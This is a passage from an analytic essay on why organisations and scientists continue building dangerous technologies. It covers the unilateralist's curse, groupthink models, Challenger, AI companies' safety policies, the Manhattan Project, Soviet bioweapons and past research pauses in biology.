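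The history of AI offers some support for this. Yudkowsky's small institute had very little power when it decided to build safe AI itself, and OpenAI's founders trusted themselves more than Google with AI before they had a company. Power can't have created those convictions, though it may have helped preserve them.

Power may also mostly free people to act on the character they already had. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested this in 2012. They first measured how much being moral mattered to students' sense of who they were, and then asked them to write about either an ordinary day or having power. Afterward, the students decided how many points, up to ten, to take from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however much they cared about being moral. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared less took about 7.5 and students who cared more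 took about 5.5. A survey of working adults found a similar pattern.

Tyler Sabey, who led the 2025 meta-analysis, has a similar view and told the W. P. Carey School of Business that "power is like caffeine". *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined studies of 14,871 people and found that temporary feelings of power had no significant overall effect on helping others. This result fits the idea that power makes kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish, but it would also fit if power did nothing. Given this ambiguity and the use of the writing task in DeCelles's experiment, the idea needs better evidence.

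Even if DeCelles's finding is true, it gives less comfort than a well-meaning founder might hope. DeCelles measured selfishness, and a very generous person can still be wrong about whether a safety test works. Power might lead someone with good intentions and poor judgement to act on both.

### "We could stop if it became too dangerous"

Many people who build a dangerous technology reassure themselves that they could stop, and Amodei has said that Anthropic would if it had to. Stopping can prevent a catastrophe only if the company notices the danger in time and its leaders agree that it is bad enough. They then have to halt the work despite pressure from investors, customers and perhaps their own staff. Even then, halting may not help if a rival carries on or somebody has already stolen the model.

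If each of these four steps has a 90% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the plan has a 66% chance of working (0.9⁴). If each has a 75% chance, the plan has a 32% chance. An executive who is slightly too optimistic about each step can therefore be badly wrong about the whole plan. Overconfidence and missing advice would cause most of their harm in the first two steps, and an exaggerated sense of control in the last two.

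Some of the control is real, since a company can switch off its own servers. But formal authority isn't always enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board wasn't trying to halt dangerous research, but a board that did try could meet the same resistance.

A company could test parts of the belief before an emergency. It could withdraw a working model from customers for a day to learn how long that takes and which contracts or internal systems get in the way. To check whether it would notice a danger, it could have one team hide a serious fault in a model, then see whether other teams find it and how many days pass before the chief executive hears. As a general accountability measure, it could also let someone other than the chief executive order a halt.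 A chief executive's assurance that they would certainly stop adds little evidence, because a person with an illusion of control would sincerely say the same.

The best evidence of a company's willingness to stop would be a past decision to stop that seriously hurt its business. Anthropic can point to its delay in releasing the first Claude, though it has since dropped its pledge to pause. The delay deserves some credit, but the company's research continued, and Anthropic was then young and had far fewer customers and investors. Halting a profitable model today, with rivals a month behind, would be much harder.

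## How organisations select and sustain belief

A group can be too willing to build a dangerous technology even if everyone in it is unbiased, well-meaning and modest. If any member can go ahead alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, and that person is the most likely to have underestimated the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

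Suppose five careful laboratories are considering a project that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With fifteen laboratories it is 79%, so the project will probably happen even though each laboratory is right nine times in ten. In general, if each of N laboratories has a chance p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

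Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, so winners tend to overpay. Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many landowners could have done so, and only one had to think that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

A laboratory can correct for the curse by treating its disagreement with the others as evidence that it is wrong. Suppose that each of the five laboratories is right nine times in ten about whether a project is safe or dangerous, and that both were equally likely to begin with. One laboratory judges the project safe, then learns that the other four judged it dangerous. If it trusts their judgement as much as its own, it should now put the odds at 729 to 1 that the project is dangerous. Even if it doesn't know what the others think, it should need more than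 a slightly favourable estimate to go ahead. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, with four possible actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above neutral by at least one standard deviation of the estimate's error.

They also suggest that the actors could vote. But people who decided long ago that a project was a bad idea may never have built the equipment to carry it out, so a vote among those able to go ahead would leave out many of them. A vote among the leading AI companies on whether to build superintelligence would have this defect.

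The same arithmetic makes agreements to stop harder to reach. If a treaty needs all five laboratories to sign, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses.

### How far the curse applies

The 41% depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that any went ahead would be only 10%. AI companies are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25%. But shared mistakes are harder to catch, because no laboratory disagrees.

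The model also assumes that the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, which anyone who makes the control argument would deny. But once one laboratory has gone ahead by mistake, the other four can use that argument to justify following, on the grounds that a careful competitor is better than none. A single misjudgement can therefore draw in all five.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people mention the curse most readily when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what we now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the mavericks who were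 right better than those who were wrong, and that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so heavily that a bias towards acting alone did some good. Neither point settles how often mavericks have been right. But even a good record with leaks and scientific heresies would be weak evidence about acting alone on a technology that could kill everyone the first time it goes badly wrong.

### Who joins and who leaves

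Selection can also make the staff of a company more confident in its work than their profession is, without anyone changing their mind. Imagine 1,000 qualified researchers who all think AI is equally dangerous. Half believe a particular company makes the world safer, and half believe it makes things worse. If 30% of the believers and 10% of the doubters take jobs there, believers make up 75% of the staff. Suppose 5% of the believers and 25% of the doubters then leave each year. If the company hires nobody else, believers make up 86% of the staff after three years.

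An employee finds that nearly all the colleagues they respect agree with them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it feels, because much of it reflects who applied for the job and who resigned. To judge how much it means, the employee would also need to ask people who turned the company down.

The example uses invented numbers and simplifies how real companies work. Hiring determines most of the character of a company that doubles in size every year, so departures matter less there than in the example. People also leave for ordinary reasons. After several waves of safety researchers left OpenAI, one safety researcher pointed out that few people in the industry stay anywhere for long, and that OpenAI's turnover was high among other staff too. To measure the effect, researchers would have to survey recruits about their beliefs before they join and again when they leave, and preferably also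 survey people who declined an offer.

Many doubters get through the filter, however strong it is. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

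Competition selects among companies too. A company that stops training stronger models soon drops out of the lead. Outsiders who look only at the leading companies will therefore find that all of them chose to continue, and may conclude that no careful company could have chosen otherwise.

### When denial spreads

Selection explains how people who agree end up in the same organisation. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou tried to explain why they might go on agreeing after bad news arrives. He assumed that people care about the future both because they will live with the outcome and because they feel hope or dread in the meantime. They can accept bad news or push it out of mind. Denial preserves their hope but leads them to carry on with a project they should drop. (The section on motivated reasoning describes how one person manages this.) Bénabou added to this by showing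 when one person's denial makes denial more attractive to others.

In a simple example, five colleagues work on a project that has an 80% chance of being sound. If they all carry on, each eventually gains 10 if the project is sound and loses 10 if it is flawed. One-fifth of each person's outcome depends on their own choice and four-fifths on the choices of the other four. Carrying on takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1 for each person. While they wait, each person feels hope or dread equal to a quarter of the gain or loss they expect.

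Then all five learn that the project is flawed. One of them, Anna, can accept the news and stop, or ignore it and carry on. Her results depend on what her colleagues do:

| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna accepts it** | 0 | −8 in losses, −2 in dread: **−10** |
| **Anna ignores it** | −3 in losses and effort, +2.5 in hope: **−0.5** | −11 in losses and effort, +1.5 in hope: **−9.5** |

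Ignoring the news costs Anna 3 in losses and effort whatever her colleagues do. If they accept it, ignoring it gains her only 2.5 in hope, so she does better to accept it. If they ignore it, her position is much worse, because they are going to carry on and she will bear most of the damage. Accepting the news would now mean living with that knowledge. By ignoring it she swaps 2 of dread for 1.5 of hope, which is worth 3.5, more than it costs. (She gets less hope in this case because she knows that her group tends to ignore bad news, and so doesn't entirely trust its optimism.)

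Each of her colleagues faces the same choice, so the group can settle into accepting the news or ignoring it, and either habit will sustain itself. If they all ignore it, each loses 9.5 when each could have lost nothing.

Bénabou worked out when a group can get stuck like this. Let g be the chance that the project is sound, H its value if it is sound, L its value if it is flawed, and a the share of a person's outcome that depends on their own choice. Both habits can sustain themselves, for some strength of hope and dread, if

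(1 − g)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. If four-fifths of the outcome depended on Anna's choice instead, the right side would be only 2. She could then avoid most of the damage by stopping, and she would accept the news whatever the others did.

Denial doesn't spread when other people's mistakes leave Anna better off. This can happen when a project is disappointing but still worth something. If Anna's football team is weaker than its players think, her teammates' excessive optimism makes them train harder, which helps her. The bad news about the team is then less painful, so she has less reason to deny it.

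The model also predicts that beliefs will spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's delusion, while managers suffer little from a worker's, so workers have more reason to share their manager's outlook than the reverse. Colleagues already in denial may refuse to listen to a dissenter, even if the group would have been better off facing facts from the start. Bénabou therefore recommends protecting dissenters in advance, while people still want to hear from them.

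According to Bénabou, the enterprises most at risk of groupthink use new and complex technology, are usually profitable but could occasionally be disastrous, and have members who can't easily leave. AI development seems to fit this description closely. An engineer can resign from an AI company but can't escape a global catastrophe by doing so, and nearly all of the harm they would suffer from one depends on what other people do.

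However, AI researchers who talk openly about extinction could only be in denial about something narrower, such as their own company's effect on the risk. The prediction about managers also fits the evidence poorly. Several employees at leading AI companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, so these employees had not adopted their leaders' outlook. People who talk to reporters may be exceptions, though.

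Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm. The supporting evidence came mostly from case studies and official inquiries into disasters. Investigators rarely examine companies whose shared optimism turned out well, and after a failure almost any confidence looks like denial. The model is best read as an explanation of how sensible people could sustain a delusion together, not as evidence that any particular group has done so.

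### The launch of Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching because of the cold weather. Officials at NASA, the American space agency, challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

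In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed their own rules, and that years of following them had taught people to accept a fault. She had begun with roughly the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, but rejected it after studying NASA's records.

The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. Tests suggested that a ring would still seal with much worse damage, and there was a second ring behind the first, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk and the shuttle kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted and widened the limits. In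 1985 gas burned through the first ring in one joint and damaged the second, and the flights continued. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers asked NASA to treat as intolerable a problem they had repeatedly called tolerable. They suspected that cold made the O-rings seal badly but couldn't prove it. They had looked mainly at flights with damaged rings, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. If they had included the flights without damage, they would have seen that rings were damaged on all four of the coldest launches but on only three of the others.

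The auditors described earlier ended up hiding violations they knew about, but Vaughan's engineers reported the damage, tested it and discussed it in formal reviews. A company therefore can't rule out this kind of drift just by being open and conscientious.

Accepting a known fault isn't always a mistake. Every complicated machine has faults, and the shuttle would never have flown if engineers had needed to explain every scratch first. The reason for accepting a fault matters more. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticised NASA for claiming a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood what was happening. Engineers who accept a fault because nothing terrible has happened yet, rather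 than because they have found its cause, are relying on luck and can't measure the risk.

### Do AI companies keep their safety promises?

In early 2026 a critic of the leading AI companies argued that they weaken or drop their safety commitments whenever these conflict with the company's power. On this account, a company will fund safety research as long as it doesn't take much away from building stronger models. Most of the staff mean well, and the leaders may too, but when keeping a promise would set the company back, they find a reason why dropping it is the responsible choice, and those who can't accept the reason leave. Through this combination of shared rationalisation and selection, a company could behave this way without anyone lying and while everyone in it felt that they were doing good.

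A safety researcher agreed with much of this but thought that people could still do very good work inside these companies. In the researcher's view, employees don't have to believe their company's justifications, and people who are easily swayed by colleagues shouldn't take such jobs. The researcher also thought that companies protect their time much more than their other resources. People who build stronger models hate when a safety review delays a release, but they mind far less if safety teams use 5% of the computing power, which is an enormous amount in absolute terms. Both sides can gain if safety researchers get money and computers and don't delay releases.

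Someone else objected that this arrangement concedes nearly everything to the critic. If safety work is never allowed to delay a release, it may just be an easy way to protect the company's reputation. The researcher replied that each side still gives up something, and that good research is still good even if the company gets some credit for it.

The critic and the researcher agree that a company will resist delays, but they disagree about how much safety research can achieve without them. If researchers can solve alignment while the company trains ever stronger models, giving them 5% of the computing power is well worth it. But even excellent research may come too late if it needs more time than competition allows.

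The critic asked for examples of a leading company making a real sacrifice for safety, and could think of only one possibility, the dispute Anthropic was then having with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The critic expected Anthropic to give in eventually or be destroyed, but promised to think better of the company if it lost the partnership, suffered greatly for it, and remained one of the leaders.

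Anthropic refused. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, along with any other customers put off by the label, and it went to court. It remained one of the leading companies. This is close to the outcome the critic had named in advance, and it counts against the claim that companies always abandon such commitments.

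The refusal is weaker evidence that Anthropic would slow down. The disputed terms limited what a customer could do with its models, and keeping them did not require the company to delay building better ones. Refusing may also have impressed recruits and other customers. A more cynical reading is that Anthropic was defending its power to set terms for the government. But Anthropic expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars and the goodwill of its own government, so it was at least taking a serious risk.

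### The policy that changed before it could bite

On 24 February, days before that break, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Besides the argument about reckless rivals, Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons. First, it had found the danger thresholds too ambiguous to tell whether a model had crossed them. For example, its models could pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards the old policy required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone.

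Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models had not crossed a threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

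So a promise meant to protect Anthropic from wishful thinking had given it a new reason to think wishfully. Karnofsky's solution makes sense if honest reports about danger are worth more than a promise the company would probably break. But the critic would also predict this solution, since Anthropic changed the rule before the rule could force it to stop. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let outsiders decide when a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky would object that a pause by Anthropic alone was a bad idea in any case.

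GovAI thought Anthropic could keep its pledge to pause and honour it, keep it and use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. GovAI's reviewers preferred the third option, though their first reaction was rather negative. They were less worried than some people because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. An insider and sympathetic outsiders therefore agreed with the critic that Anthropic was unlikely to keep its most demanding promise.

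Anthropic also made smaller changes to the policy. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it decided that the security standard for that level need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Between April and July 2026 it issued four more versions of the policy.

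This list resembles the pattern Vaughan described, but it is selective. The same revisions also added requirements, including reports on how dangerous the models are and a process for staff to report breaches anonymously. Several of the listed changes had sensible explanations. Testing every three months, for instance, had left too little time to improve the tests. One can tell learning from drift by asking whether Anthropic discovered that a requirement did little for safety or only that it was hard to meet. The change on insiders involved some of each. Anthropic argued that few employees would be able to steal a model and that the main threats came from elsewhere, while Karnofsky wrote that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

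Anthropic did keep some commitments. To meet its third level, it built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It kept them even though they sometimes block harmless requests and annoy customers, and it still couldn't prove they were necessary. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this protection without something like the policy, because the work required help from many departments that had other priorities. He says the policy worked best when a goal was ambitious but achievable. This fits the safety researcher's view fairly well, since the filters took money and effort but didn't stop Anthropic from training its next model.

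Under the current policy, Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Bénabou's advice to protect dissenters before anyone needs them supports such rules, though the rules can't make managers listen.

### Twenty per cent of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received the promised share.

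This counts against the safety researcher's argument that companies will give up computing power fairly easily. The researcher agreed that the episode reflected badly on OpenAI, but blamed the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal, which Sutskever had voted for. They also thought that OpenAI had lost more goodwill by breaking the promise than it had gained by making it. If so, even a completely selfish company should have kept the promise or made a smaller one, which suggests a feud or bad management at least as much as a steady pursuit of power. Still, the team lost its resources whatever the cause, and a safety plan is fragile if it fails when its sponsors fall out with the chief executive.

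The disagreements Mills reported in November 2026 have not yet been resolved. Employees with direct knowledge of the unreleased models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. That delay is the sort of example the critic asked for, because the company gave up time for security. How strong the evidence is depends on how long the delay lasted and whether rivals gained from it.

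Insiders were also debating whether to use the strongest models only internally. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but, as Anthropic pointed out, it would not make a model safe. It would also leave fewer outsiders able to examine the models. The people best placed to judge the danger would then be those whom the companies had hired and who had chosen to stay.

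## When scientists went on and when they stopped

People who build a dangerous technology because they fear a rival seldom learn what they would do if the rival dropped out, but the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb, and almost all of them carried on after it became clear, by the end of 1944, that there wouldn't be one.

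Soviet biologists spent two decades turning diseases into weapons to match an American programme that no longer existed. Other biologists paused some experiments on genes in 1974 and on bird flu in 2012. In December 2024, several scientists who had hoped to build "mirror" bacteria asked everyone not to make them.

### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

Scientists who built the atomic bomb knew how dangerous it was. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in *The Franck Report*, a secret memorandum, that they lived with the vision of a "Pearl Harbor disaster, repeated in thousandfold magnification" in every major American city. They said they had helped to create this danger because German scientists were working on such a weapon and the German government would have no scruples about using it.

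Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Britain, had a narrower reason. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him recalling that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He never imagined dropping it, even on the Germans.

Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat he feared an arms race between East and West. Late that year, when it became evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

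Rotblat gathered from conversations, both before he resigned and long afterwards, why others who had feared Germany stayed. Most often they were curious whether their calculations were right, and thought the argument about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide. He was writing 40 years later, and because he had left, he may not be the fairest judge of those who stayed. But he admitted that he couldn't promise to act differently if it happened again.

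Rotblat's departure had almost no chance of influencing anyone. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Robert Wilson, who headed a division at Los Alamos, apparently never heard that Rotblat had left. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the 1981 documentary *Day After Trinity*, Wilson says he knew of nobody who had left at the time or even suggested it. Glover thought that one refusal can make the next one easier, but that only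 works if people know about the first.

### A new reason to finish

Wilson came closer than most to raising the question openly. He had been a pacifist before the war, and early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the gadget being the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that it would get him into trouble with the security officers, then came along and dominated the discussion. In National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson remembered about 20 people in a very cold building, asking why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was as good as won. (In the documentary he put the number between 30 and 50.)

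The physicists left the meeting with a new reason to continue. Delegates were about to gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and the physicists suspected that the military would try to keep the bomb secret. The delegates would then plan the peace without knowing about the most destructive weapon in the world. So the physicists agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it in time for the conference. Wilson called this a "rationalization", though he may only have meant that it was their rationale.

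The argument was respectable, but it had a deadline. The conference opened on 25 April 1945 and closed on 26 June, when the delegates signed the United Nations charter. The first test of the bomb took place on 16 July. If people kept working because of this argument, some of them should have reconsidered when the deadline passed, but neither of Wilson's accounts mentions anyone doing so.

Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's brother and also a physicist, had a simpler explanation. He said in the documentary that most of the fervour for the bomb had been anti-fascist, but that when Germany surrendered "nobody slowed up one little bit". He said this was because "the machinery had caught us in its trap" and they were anxious to get the thing to work, not because of Japan. Los Alamos had sped up, moving to six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed. Wilson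 remembered working almost every night until he nearly dropped, and said it was very hard to stop and think.

None of this shows that they were wrong to continue. The war with Japan was still killing enormous numbers of people, and a scientist who expected the bomb to shorten it had a strong reason to finish. But Rotblat had joined to stop a bomb from being used, and shortening the war meant using one. That change of purpose should have taken some thought. Wilson gave up his security clearance after the war and never worked on bombs again. He said he couldn't understand why, given everything he believed, he had not walked away when Germany was defeated.

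Walking away would not have ended the project. Only the government could do that, and it wanted the bomb.

### Protests from Chicago, and Teller's reply

The most organised dissent came from Chicago. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the laboratory there had finished its main task, so its scientists had more time and distance to reconsider than people at Los Alamos.

Franck and colleagues argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, because it would destroy the trust that any international control of nuclear weapons would need. They proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island. They didn't expect secrecy to protect the United States for long, and thought other countries might overcome its head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with some help from spies. They also rejected the argument that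 Congress would want a return on its money, since Americans had paid for large stocks of poison gas and were content to leave them unused.

But they did not ask for the work to stop. They argued that even someone who thought an arms race was inevitable should want to delay its start, so that the United States could learn to make bomb fuel from more abundant materials and build a substantial stockpile.

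Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, sent President Truman a petition on 17 July, the day after the test, with 69 other signatures. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he wrote that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack during the war. He, too, did not ask for an end to making the bomb, but he asked Truman not to use it on Japan unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused to surrender. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which went out with an earlier draft, he reminded colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for having kept silent. According to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

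Edward Teller declined to help Szilard. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, said he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the things they were working on were so terrible that no protest would save their souls. "I worked because the problems interested me," he wrote, adding that it would have been hard for him to hold back. He didn't claim to have been doing his duty. He would quit if Szilard persuaded him, but he saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He thought using the bomb in combat might even be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal.

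Teller added that inventing the bomb gave scientists no right to a say in how it was used, and that the people as a whole should decide. This is a decent democratic principle, but the people couldn't decide how to use a weapon they had never heard of. Teller saw this problem and wanted the secrecy lifted, though only when the military situation allowed.

Later in life, Teller occasionally claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Martian Perspectives* (2012) contrasts that claim with this letter. No such letter survives for most people in these cases, so historians have to rely on what those people remembered afterwards.

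### The Soviet germ weapons programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an agency that passed as civilian. Ken Alibek, a physician from Kazakhstan, was its first deputy chief from 1988 and defected to the United States in 1992. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on the programme, about 32,000 of them under him at Biopreparat. The programme stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax weapons and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague.

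The staff had good reason to know how dangerous this was. According to a New York Review of Books essay on Alibek's memoir, a scientist named Nikolai Ustinov accidentally injected his thumb with Marburg virus in 1988 and died two weeks later. The virus recovered from his organs was more virulent than the laboratory's strain, so the programme adopted it.

Officials told the scientists that the Americans were using the treaty as cover to keep making weapons. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek says he strongly believed this until he toured the old American sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned. His superior had told him to come back with evidence of weapons, and another general had threatened to dismiss subordinates who found none. Alibek reported that there was no programme. He left the army in January and his other posts in February.

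He seems to have left, as Rotblat did, when his reason for the work disappeared, but he also lost his employer and his country within a year, so the timing doesn't show which loss made him leave. The Soviet Union collapsed in the same month as his tour. British and American inspectors had already found clear evidence of the Soviet programme that January, and the New York Review suggests that he then realised the programme had been exposed.

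Alibek also had reasons to say that he was deceived, since it makes his part in preparing for mass murder look less bad. Experts doubted some of his production figures, including a claim that one plant could make 80 to 100 tons of smallpox virus a year. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that the government's documents are still classified and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Alibek is a good witness to what officials told him, but he is guessing when he writes that the most senior of them "must have known all along" that there was no American programme.

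Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the programme that suggests Soviet leaders were fooled too, by false stories that American intelligence spread about a secret American germ warfare effort. If so, the United States helped to create the threat it was trying to avoid.

Soviet biologists had other motives besides fear. Their field had fallen behind the West, and Zilinskas writes that they chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. By Alibek's account, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded sceptical generals to support the idea, and according to the New York Review he obtained about $100 million for a new institute. Alibek enjoyed the research and never worked out how to reconcile it with his oath to do no harm. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes a meeting in 1988 at which Alibek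 calculated how long it would take to fill a missile's ten warheads with anthrax. He did not remember thinking at all about the millions of people it would kill. He was earning as much as a government minister, and his rank brought privileges that mattered more than the money.

Leaving the weapons work could be dangerous. An engineer named Markin took early retirement to live in his mother's village, where the KGB had to watch him. Alibek's superior later told Alibek, with some glee, that Markin had been drinking, gone for a swim and never returned. President Boris Yeltsin banned the work in 1992, but Zilinskas believes that parts of it continue.

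### The pause on recombinant DNA

While the Soviet Union was preparing to use genetic engineering in weapons, some of the biologists who had invented it were wondering whether it was safe to use at all. In 1971 Paul Berg, at Stanford, was planning to splice DNA from a monkey virus into DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

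In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. These experiments would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The group argued that nobody knew whether the experiments were dangerous, and several of them were giving up work that they were better placed to do than almost anyone.

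Around 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and a few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the dangers came to seem smaller.

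Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the pause, which is why Asilomar is the usual example of scientific self-restraint. But the restraint was modest. The pause lasted about seven months, covered part of one field, and ended with the researchers back at work under rules they had largely proposed themselves. Accepting those rules also made Congress less likely to impose stricter ones. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, even though the new technique was most likely to kill someone if people used it for that purpose.

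James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think that the alarm had been a mistake. He may have been right about the risk, but nobody knew that in 1974, and scientists could begin to find out with a delay of only a few months.

### Bird flu and the rules that followed

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape or that somebody would copy the work.

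In January 2012 a group of 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. The pause lasted a year. When they ended it, they said they had meant to give governments time to review their safety rules, and that many had now done so. They said researchers in countries that hadn't decided, including the United States, should wait. They also argued that H5N1 might evolve the same ability in nature, and that they had a responsibility to prepare for it.

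That last argument resembles the replacement claim, with evolution in place of a competitor. It is better than the usual version in one respect, because progress at a laboratory in Rotterdam does not make a virus in a duck evolve faster, so there is no race pressure. But an escaped laboratory virus would add to the natural danger, and the chance of an escape was much the same in 2013 as in 2012. The researchers had met the condition they set themselves, but it concerned rules and reviews rather than the likelihood of an accident.

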